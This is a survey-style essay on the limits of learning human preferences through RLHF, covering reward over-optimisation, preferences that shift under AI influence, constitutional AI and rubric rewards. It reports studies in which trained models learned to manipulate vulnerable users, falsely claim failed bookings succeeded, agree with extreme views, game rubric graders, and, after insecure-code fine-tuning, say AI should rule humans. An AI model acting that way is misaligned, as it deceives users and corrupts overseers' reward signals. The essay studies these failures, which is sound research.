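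This doesn't prove that they had no preference. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember the other, and some of their explanations drew on the response they had really chosen. In addition, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps on at least one measure. Still, if someone doesn't notice a minute later that their choice was swapped, their preference probably wasn't strong. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices influenced what people chose afterwards, so a false record can help create a preference.

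A reward model can reasonably treat some of this variation as noise, but not all of it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that training on a weak preference for A is reasonable if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, and that people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. This approach fails when the variation comes from the wording of a question, because more answers to the same wording only repeat the same bias. It also fails for Ana, because she clicked without knowing what she wanted, so the average of her clicks isn't something she wants.

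Better inference from behaviour may not help either. In another essay, Christiano doubts that ambitious learning would work even for a system that had a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. Copying the table would only reproduce the person's behaviour, including the mistakes, and doing better would require a separate account of which choices were mistakes. A simple account is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

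*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also concludes that interacting with an AI system helps form people's preferences. If Ana comes to like messages in her father's voice, the app's first few messages may be part of the reason.

### Detecting, asking and waiting

A system could treat unfamiliar situations differently if it could recognise them. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple method that flags a comparison when the reward model gives both answers low scores. Given one familiar and one translated example, the method identified the translated one 63% of the time when only the post was in another language and 77% when everything was, compared with 50% for guessing. It may work poorly partly because it relies on the overall level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't determine.

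When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a system with such error rates flags mostly familiar ones. Even in the easiest case, a threshold that passed 95% of familiar inputs also passed 60% of unfamiliar ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the system would flag 40 of them and miss 60, and it would also flag 495 familiar inputs. The error rates come from one small model from 2023, and newer methods may do better.

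A better detector of strange text would still miss some important cases. The question about savings looks like any other question about money, and the app's messages look like her father's. Another approach is to keep several reward functions that all fit the feedback and check whether they disagree about the new case. The four pairs of weights in the first table agree on every training example but disagree about the savings. This works only if the set includes the right alternatives, which is hard to ensure when nobody has thought of the distinction.

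When the reward functions disagree, a cautious system can score each option by the lowest value it gets under any of them. With the four pairs of weights, the instructions and the warning both have a lowest score of 0, the same as doing nothing. An answer that half satisfies both aims, perhaps by explaining how to invest a small part of the savings, scores 1.5 under every pair, so the system chooses it. But a user who would have given the warning 3 gets only 1.5. With enough reward functions, every option may score badly under at least one of them, and the system then does nothing useful.

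The system could also ask the user before acting. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a method by Sha and colleagues that trains agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Limiting questions to sensitive actions makes sense because every question interrupts someone, and people who receive too many may start confirming without reading. If a mistake is 10 times as bad as an interruption, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad, as emptying a bank account might be, a chance above 0.1% is enough.

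Developers can collect new feedback instead, which takes more work at first but means they don't have to ask every user. In the savings example, a modest amount would be enough. If 20 of 100 raters preferred the instructions, the difference between the two weights would be about −1.4, with a margin of error of 0.5. It is harder to realise beforehand that the two aims can conflict. Judging agents is also slow, since raters may have to read dozens of steps. Li and colleagues avoided this by using a program instead, but that works only when a correct tool call is known.

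None of this is enough when people have no preference yet. If Ana is asked whether she wants to hear from her father, she will answer, but she might give the opposite answer to a different question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording alone can change people's choices. A developer can reduce the problem by describing the choice in more than one way, allowing "I don't know", and asking again later. That takes more of Ana's time, and she may still not know.

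A reader of Christiano's essay suggests that the default in such cases should be to protect the person's ability to decide for herself, even if this satisfies fewer of her preferences. For Ana, that would mean not sending the messages until she asks for them. Waiting would do her little harm, because the app can still produce them next year. But if her father were still alive and she were unsure whether to record his voice, waiting could take the choice away from her.

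## Situations the AI system itself brings about

An AI system can cause situations that its feedback never covered. Training moves its answers away from the ones that raters compared, its conversations can change the people who rate it, and the technologies it helps to create may give people choices that nobody has faced before. Researchers have measured how training shifts answers, mostly with artificial raters, but they have measured only parts of how AI systems change people. So far, they have only arguments about what new technologies might do to human judgement.

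### How far a reward model can be pushed

Studying over-optimisation directly would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the true reward.

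The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the system writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n takes the kept answers further from what the system would normally write. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence from normal is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of this divergence and found that the gain in true reward follows

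$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

For reinforcement learning, it follows

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model and method. (This β is not the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting point.)

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and returns to zero at d = 10. The learned score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that score would think the system was steadily improving.

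With these numbers, the peak is out of reach in practice, because reaching d = 5 would require choosing from about 200 billion answers. A less robust reward model has a larger β. If β is 0.3, the true reward peaks at 0.83 when the developer picks from about 43 answers, and it falls to 0.66 with 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

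With reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 give a peak of 1.36 at d = 2.7 and a return to zero at d = 7.4. The two methods' values of d aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting point for the same gain.

Some of the shortfall comes from ordinary noise. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error, and the two vary equally, answers that score 2 points above average are only 1 point better on average. This noise slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it.

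The reversal probably comes from answers unlike any in the training data, such as answers far longer than those raters compared. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to such failures, and β shrinks as reward models get larger.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising the system for straying from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty didn't raise the true reward at any given distance from that point, though they warn that other settings might give a different result. A system with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. But a comparison of two sizes of a 2022 model is weak evidence against NVIDIA's later warning about more capable systems, and Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to break down for systems that could actively manipulate the reward model.

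Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, much as other biases grew when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

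### What more feedback can buy

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the answers the system now writes, retrain the reward model on them, and continue training the system. This gives the reward model data on kinds of answers for which it had none.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they give

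$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round out to d = 7.4 ends with a true reward of zero. Two rounds covering the same total distance give 2.6, and four give 5.1. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also leaves the loss from noise unchanged.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of feedback with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. With only one round, the true reward eventually fell below its starting level. After four rounds, it stayed positive even when the model had moved far from its starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

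Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the system from its original state each round worked better than continuing from the previous round. Systems that continued after over-optimising rarely recovered, and on average their true reward didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. The advantage of restarting complicates the calculation above, which assumes that each round builds on the one before.

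Collecting more comparisons in a single batch has a surprisingly low ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed divergence, σ the spread of true rewards, and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

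M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and contain no information about any others, so the system can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. If the values of answers follow a normal distribution, the best of m answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, which grows very slowly with m. With σ and p both equal to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9, and a million allow at most 5.4.

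The same formula suggests that the divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3. A developer risks over-optimisation by allowing more than this and wastes feedback by allowing less.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model with noiseless labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward achieved, and log M itself accounted for 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the results for that model slightly better. The exact curve for small reward models is therefore uncertain, but returns clearly diminish fast.

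They haven't tested the result on human preferences or by training a system, and it doesn't cover feedback collected in response to what the system has learned. All these experiments with an artificial judge measure how a learned score drifts from the judge it imitates. They can't measure what happens when the judge is wrong about what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

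### When the people giving feedback change

Fresh feedback helps if the people giving it still want the same things, but using the system may have changed what they want. In the previous section's example, Ana has no view on messages in her dead father's voice until an app sends her some.

Suppose 30% of the app's users like such messages at first, and each round of messages wins over a tenth of those who don't. A reward model fitted to the users' initial comparisons would score sending a message 0.85 lower than not sending one. After four rounds of messages and retraining, 54% of users like the messages, and the model would score sending one 0.16 higher than not sending one. Every comparison was honest and the reward model was accurate throughout, but the app helped create the preference it now satisfies. The data don't show whether users discovered something about themselves or just got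 used to the messages.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the reward function of somebody in that state. The total reward for a series of actions is then

$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t)$$

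where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is what the system does. The same action can be good under one θ and bad under another, so someone has to decide which θ to use. Ordinary training has no θ in its formulas, but developers still choose one through when and from whom they collect feedback.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, and each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time. Leaving him alone scores 0. Bob would currently object to the theories, so showing him the first one scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, for whom each further one scores +100. Showing him three in a row scores +100 in total, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

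Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can change only once and permanently. If the changed person's average reward can be higher than anything achievable without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximises reward as the person experiences it will cause the change.

They then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count:

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
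|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any means of winning people over will do |
| The person's at the start | The system holds people to old wishes, or fulfils a wish they come to hate |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and may still influence them |
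| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person's now, ignoring everything later | Influence that works at once still pays, and the system can't plan |
| That of one version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person into another |
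| Every possible version's, each doing at least as well as without the system | A single objecting version can leave doing nothing as the only option |

A system judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing from changing later ones, but it can still serve that person badly. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy and he would hate it once he became one. A system that served his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there. The initial preferences can also be harmful themselves. If a therapy chatbot learned what a user wanted while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it might encourage those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

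According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary RLHF resembles judging an answer by the preferences a person has at the end of the interaction, because raters score the answer after reading it. If the answer flattered or misled them, their scores reflect that influence.

Shortening the system's planning horizon helps with only some kinds of influence. A system that plans just one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, because that step scores −100. But it does have an incentive to show clickbait, which people click on now and resent later. A system with a longer horizon would take that later resentment into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations partly to avoid clickbait.

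The formulas also can't be used to determine which changes are bad. If Bob were a pupil who hated mathematics and came to love it, the same numbers could describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either build systems so cautious that they do little or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. The researchers are mildly hopeful because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends and children whose wishes change.

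Their examples are deliberately tiny. They prove that each answer can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in a language model. Over several rounds, they trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and produced the ratings.

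The researchers chose four settings in which users might reward bad behaviour: emotional support, booking travel, advice on a risky decision, and political questions. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage harmful wishes, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, and agree with extreme opinions.

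The researchers then made most of the simulated users in the emotional-support setting reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and treat them differently, while behaving properly with everyone else.

A majority of sensible raters can protect the rest only if the system treats everyone alike. Suppose flattery earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the others, while honest advice earns 0 from everybody. Flattering everyone earns −0.96 on average. But a system that can tell users apart can flatter only the vulnerable 2%, earning +1 from each, and give everyone else honest advice, earning 0. A system needs information about users to meet context-dependent preferences, and that same information makes this targeting possible.

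The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

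These experiments show what training can produce from a given pattern of ratings, but not how common that pattern is among real people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't represent most users and that their set-up for risky decisions is unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users rating this way would be enough to produce these effects. The GPT-4o update and the high ratings that Claude users gave to potentially disempowering conversations make this plausible.

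The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people change. In the emotional-support and political settings, each conversation lasted a single turn, and the model mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that the simulated users already had.

### How far AI systems move opinions

Real people change their opinions after talking to AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four who had been world champions. The debaters voted for the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

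They shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI shifted opinions by a further 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), or about 13 points in total.

This is much firmer evidence than a simulation, but it measures something narrower than Carroll and colleagues' problem. An opinion about a policy isn't the same as a preference about how an assistant should behave, and a system that persuades well in a debate may not persuade anybody when its task is to book a flight. The shift could also partly reflect good arguments. Still, a system that out-argues world-class debaters has an ability it could use if training gave it an incentive to influence its raters. Researchers have measured the incentive in simulation and the ability in experiments with people, but these studies don't show the whole loop, in which ordinary training on approval changes what real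 users want and those users' feedback then trains the next version.

### Whether human values can keep up

Some AI safety researchers have argued since 2018 that AI systems could create situations in which people's own judgement fails, even if developers solved the problems above and the systems sincerely tried to do what people want. The evidence for this claim consists of analogies and examples, because the conditions it concerns don't exist yet.

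Machine learning models can fail on unfamiliar inputs, especially ones that someone has chosen to fool them. Human values also formed in a limited range of circumstances, so people may judge well within that range and almost arbitrarily outside it.

Even a well-meaning AI system could put people in situations where their judgment is unreliable. It could give them new powers faster than their moral ideas can adjust, or invent pastimes far harder to resist than today's video games and social media. If it looked for what people most want by generating many options and keeping their favorites, it could end up selecting options they overrate, just as best-of-n selection can pick outputs that a reward model overrates. And if someone asked for moral arguments, it might produce one that was extremely persuasive and wrong.

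Suppose the creatures in a computer game evolve until they seem conscious. Human instincts didn't develop to judge whether switching the game off would be wrong. Leaving it running isn't a safe default, since it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

Critics reply that people, unlike image classifiers, can notice that a situation is strange and think it through. Explicit reasoning has worked well in a world very different from the one in which humans evolved. Others trust instinct more than reasoning. If a grand theory implies that a whole class of people must die, the feeling that this is wrong should stop people from acting on the theory. Defenders of the argument accept that reasoning and instinct can check each other. But both can go wrong in the same way, as they seem to in cults, and a person who notices a conflict between them still doesn't know which to follow.

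A more philosophical objection is that Ana's values can't be wrong if they are themselves the standard, and that she might simply be indifferent to something wholly alien. One reply is that some values seem less arbitrary than others. A value that someone has held since childhood and can justify is more clearly her own than one that a stray cosmic ray produced in her brain. Another reply is that people apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, and that picture can be wrong. Donors to an ineffective charity may have excellent values but misjudge how much good they are doing.

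A capable AI system that shared its users' values might foresee the danger and avoid it if they cared about it, but some users won't. Even when a user does care, the system may face choices it can't settle without asking her, and asking could influence her answer. It may then change her values while trying to respect them, unless it is so cautious that it does little.

The danger grows if other people's AI systems try to change her values on purpose. Training a system to persuade is relatively straightforward, because a developer can measure whether people changed their minds. It is harder to train a system to protect people from manipulation, because nobody has a reliable test for distinguishing manipulation from useful information. Cutting a person off from outside influence would protect her but also stop her from learning.

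Some critics agree that people can judge badly in unfamiliar situations but think it is more urgent to make AI systems that try to do what their users want. They would leave the problem of bad judgment until later, when better AI systems could help. Defenders of the argument reply that an AI system might speed up the invention of new technologies much more than it speeds up moral thinking. People would then have to make the hardest decisions before they had that help.

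One proposed safeguard is to have the system follow what people would conclude in a safe, familiar setting, with time to think and no one trying to manipulate them. One objection is that these people might lack relevant experience. For example, the writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it himself. Supporters answer that people in the safe setting could choose new experiences when they felt ready. However, nobody knows how to build such a setting or reliably predict what people in it would conclude.

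Another proposal is to train the people who supervise AI systems to reason more carefully and recognise the limits of their judgement. The systems could then learn from them to consider whether people are ready for a technology before providing it. This plan would give the supervisors a great deal of power, which might corrupt the judgement it relies on.

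## What pretraining and written principles add to feedback

Before a reward model is trained on comparisons, it is a language model that has learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, including eulogies, advice columns and accounts of family quarrels. To predict such text well, it probably has to represent much of what people care about and how that varies with their circumstances. If so, feedback only has to select Ana's preferences from those the model already represents, rather than teach them from scratch.

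Selecting among preferences a model already represents can take very little data. Suppose a model represents 1,000 possible preferences and one of them is Ana's. If every comparison rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten comparisons are enough. If her answers are wrong a quarter of the time, each one carries about 19% as much information, and the minimum rises to about 53 comparisons. But the comparisons have to distinguish between the candidates. Thousands of choices between recipes wouldn't show whether she cares more about getting what she asked for or about what is good for her.

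If this view is right, a few examples should be enough to teach a model a preference, and the model should apply it sensibly to new cases, because it learned the underlying concept in pretraining rather than from the examples.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models can match their fine-tuned versions if they get enough attempts at each task, and concludes that the harder problem is getting them to use their abilities reliably. The evidence is weaker for matters of taste. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but if it writes 100 eulogies, someone still has to pick out the good one.

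### Learning to judge from a few examples

Generative reward models are a good test of the first prediction because they use a language model's existing ability to read and reason. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one in two stages. First, a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3, explained why the preferred answer in a pair was better, and the reward model learned to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations. Then the reward model wrote its own reasoning about pairs of answers and received +1 when its verdict matched the recorded choice and −1 when it didn't.

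When RM-R1 judges a new pair of answers, it first sorts the request into one of two types. If the request needs mathematics, code or several steps of deduction, the model solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution. For other requests, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, explains the weights, and judges the answers by that rubric.

In one example, a user asked for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot listed 11 symptoms without explanation, and another gave seven with explanations. A version of the reward model RM-R1 without the first training stage preferred the bare list because it was comprehensive and well organised. The full RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose the other answer, on the grounds that skin lesions and vision loss weren't typical symptoms. The point about vision loss is doubtful, since sickle-cell disease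 can damage the retina. Written reasons let a developer spot such a mistake but don't prevent it.

Across three benchmarks, the best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5%, compared with 78.8% for the best score-only model. This lead came entirely from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 was 13 points ahead. It trailed by 4 points on the original RewardBench and slightly on RMB.

The results fit the first prediction fairly well. Chen and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 85.8% on RewardBench before any training as a judge, and full training raised this to 91.4%. When trained only to imitate the 8,700 explanations, the model averaged 79.2% across the three benchmarks, only 2 points below the full procedure.

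But the starting model had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, and the explanations came from models whose developers had used far more feedback, so neither the starting model nor its teachers had learned from pretraining alone. The result shows that a good judge can be copied with few examples, which is a weaker claim than saying that pretraining supplies one.

The experiment also suggests that reasoning helps. The same model, trained on the same full dataset to give only a verdict, averaged 77.4%, almost 4 points below RM-R1. The rubrics contributed little. Of the 5.6 points gained on RewardBench, 3.7 came from reinforcement learning without rubrics and another 0.6 from adding them. The RM-R1 models in *Beyond Correctness* differed widely on creative writing, so the method doesn't work equally well in every model.

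### Values that come with the base model

Where feedback leaves a preference open, pretraining can fill in one that no rater expressed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

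The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The same difference appeared in the probabilities the pretrained models gave these words before any preference training.

To test whether feedback removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons, and both still differed from a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another pair of reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developers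 had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

One-word answers to odd questions are a narrow test, and a preference for "Freedom" may hardly affect advice about a pension. But the result limits the first prediction. A few examples may be enough when people want what the base model already favours, but changing what it favours can take 100,000 examples. Ordinary comparisons also rarely cover love and freedom, so developers partly decide which one a model favours when they choose the base model, without consulting anyone.

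### Extending to new cases

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect the second prediction to hold. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Feedback that rewards patience in a few conversations would then also make other traits of a patient character more likely. Anthropic's shorter statement of the idea, *persona selection model*, adds that humanlike behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

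The best-known evidence for such broad effects comes from a case where they were harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions. It said, for example, that AI should rule over humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

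The persona account explains the contrast well, because secretly sabotaging a user's code suits a malicious character and helping a teacher doesn't. Both predictions came true in a sense. A few thousand examples changed a great deal, and the change extended coherently to new subjects, but in a direction nobody had intended. Whether feedback selects the right character depends on what the examples imply about who would behave that way, and developers may not notice what they imply.

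Other evidence counts against the prediction. Models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. If feedback had selected a careful character, the models should have stayed careful when given tools.

One response is to teach values earlier, through documents like those used in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses such documents to make models more compassionate towards animals. It cites findings that behaviour learned this way carries over to new contexts more reliably than behaviour learned through fine-tuning. The researchers argue that this is because fine-tuning mainly changes a model's later layers, which govern behaviour in particular contexts, and hardly changes the earlier ones, which represent beliefs. They acknowledge that they lacked the computing power for a clean comparison of the two approaches.

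### Written principles

Developers can also put what they want into written principles. Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 as constitutional AI. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model uses a principle to pick the better of two answers. The developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on choices by human raters, and run reinforcement learning as usual.

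Anthropic explained that the model used only one principle, drawn from the list, for each critique or comparison. Suppose two principles conflict, with accuracy favouring answer A and kindness favouring answer B, and the model draws each equally often. Half the choices then go to each answer, so the reward model learns a reward gap of zero between them. If two of three principles favour A, the gap is log 2, or 0.69, regardless of which principle matters most in that conversation. The principle behind each choice is hidden context because the reward model doesn't see it.

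Later documents give more guidance on conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks the company's rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. OpenAI also uses a method called deliberative alignment, which trains models to recall its safety policies and reason about them before answering. A judge with access to the policies scores the results. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the reasons for its guidance and relies on the model's judgement. These reasons should help in situations the writers didn't foresee, provided the model extends the reasons as the writers would.

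Principles still leave wide discretion to whoever applies them, since different principles can favour different answers. For example, if a user says that she is tired and can't concentrate, accuracy might favour listing possible illnesses, caution might favour sending her to a doctor, and reducing anxiety might favour telling her to rest. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured this discretion in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They had GPT-4o decide which answer each of 21 principles from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, favoured in pairs from two safety datasets.

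At least two principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the others, the principles either agreed or didn't favour either answer. When the principles agreed, human raters had still chosen the opposite answer in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and 14.4% in the other dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. The raters may have cared about something the principles didn't cover, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of the principles.

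The researchers also worked out how raters ranked the principles, using the same formula that links scores to choices. If raters side with one principle over another in 73% of conflicts, the first principle's weight is 1 higher than the second's. HH-RLHF's raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. Nobody had written down this order, and Anthropic had largely let the raters use their own intuitions about what was harmful.

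Two reward models trained on the raters' choices learned the raters' order of principles fairly well, reversing 14% and 21% of pairs. The language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44% of pairs, compared with 50% for an unrelated order. They had reversed 69% and 39% before this training, so it didn't bring them closer to the raters.

This evidence that preferences can get lost between the reward model and the trained system is weaker than it looks, because Buyl and colleagues asked the language models to pick between two answers and didn't examine what the models themselves wrote. When the principles all agreed, one of the models, Llama-3 8B, contradicted them about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. It may just have been bad at picking between answers.

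### Splitting quality into criteria

A rubric narrows this discretion by replacing general principles with criteria for one particular request. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here s_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and w_i is the criterion's weight, which is negative for things to avoid. A mathematics problem with a known answer is the special case of a single criterion, as *Rubrics as Rewards* points out.

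When points for separate criteria are added together, an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting easy criteria, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes. Suppose a user reports chest pain. Telling him to call an ambulance is worth 5 points, and four lesser criteria, such as a clear layout and a list of possible causes, are worth 2 each. An answer that meets all four but never mentions an ambulance scores 8/13, or 62%. An answer that tells him to call an ambulance and meets one other criterion scores 7/13, or 54%, so reinforcement learning would favour the first answer, even though it is the dangerous one.

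*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured the effects of such training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit.

On medical questions, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made similar mistakes, giving credit for half of a two-part criterion, for a point the answer only implied, or for something merely on the same topic.

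A better grader solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

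This is probably because rubrics mostly reward what someone can list. When the researchers classified 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about errors or things to avoid carried 8.6%. Listing facts that an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. As training went on, answers grew much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

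This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't vary the balance of the criteria. The judges were all language models. Doctors wrote less lopsided rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, so some of the imbalance comes from how people or models write the rubrics.

Several proposed remedies change how the criteria affect the score. One groups criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them, which would deal with the missing ambulance. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has the grader raise the weight of things to avoid, until violating one lowers the score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it. That restores some of the discretion that rubrics were meant to remove, because the grader decides how much each fault matters. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric as written but scores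 a random selection of its criteria each time, so the system can't rely on any one of them. None of these remedies can penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

Written principles also can't reward a quality that nobody knows how to describe, such as the dry way Ana's father put things. Training on a list of facts about him would probably produce a longer eulogy that covers more of his life, but it might sound less like him.

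### Knowing a preference and acting on it

Suppose a model can reliably predict which of two eulogies Ana would prefer. Optimists would say that most of the problem is solved, because developers can use the model's predictions as the reward or ask it to write what she would like. Sceptics reply that recognising a good answer differs from producing one, and that training rewards what the model writes, however well it predicts her preferences. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter raises a related worry that reinforcement learning on a large enough scale might distort the character that earlier training selected.

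The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. A safety reminder made some models much less likely to misuse their tools, so they had learned more than their earlier behavior showed, but some misuse continued. Buyl and colleagues' reward models learned raters' priorities but didn't pass them on to the models they were used to train, although the test didn't examine what those models wrote.

Mahmoud and colleagues have a measure that comes closer. They put the rubric in the prompt, let the model write answers, and then calculate how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric:

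$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\big]$$

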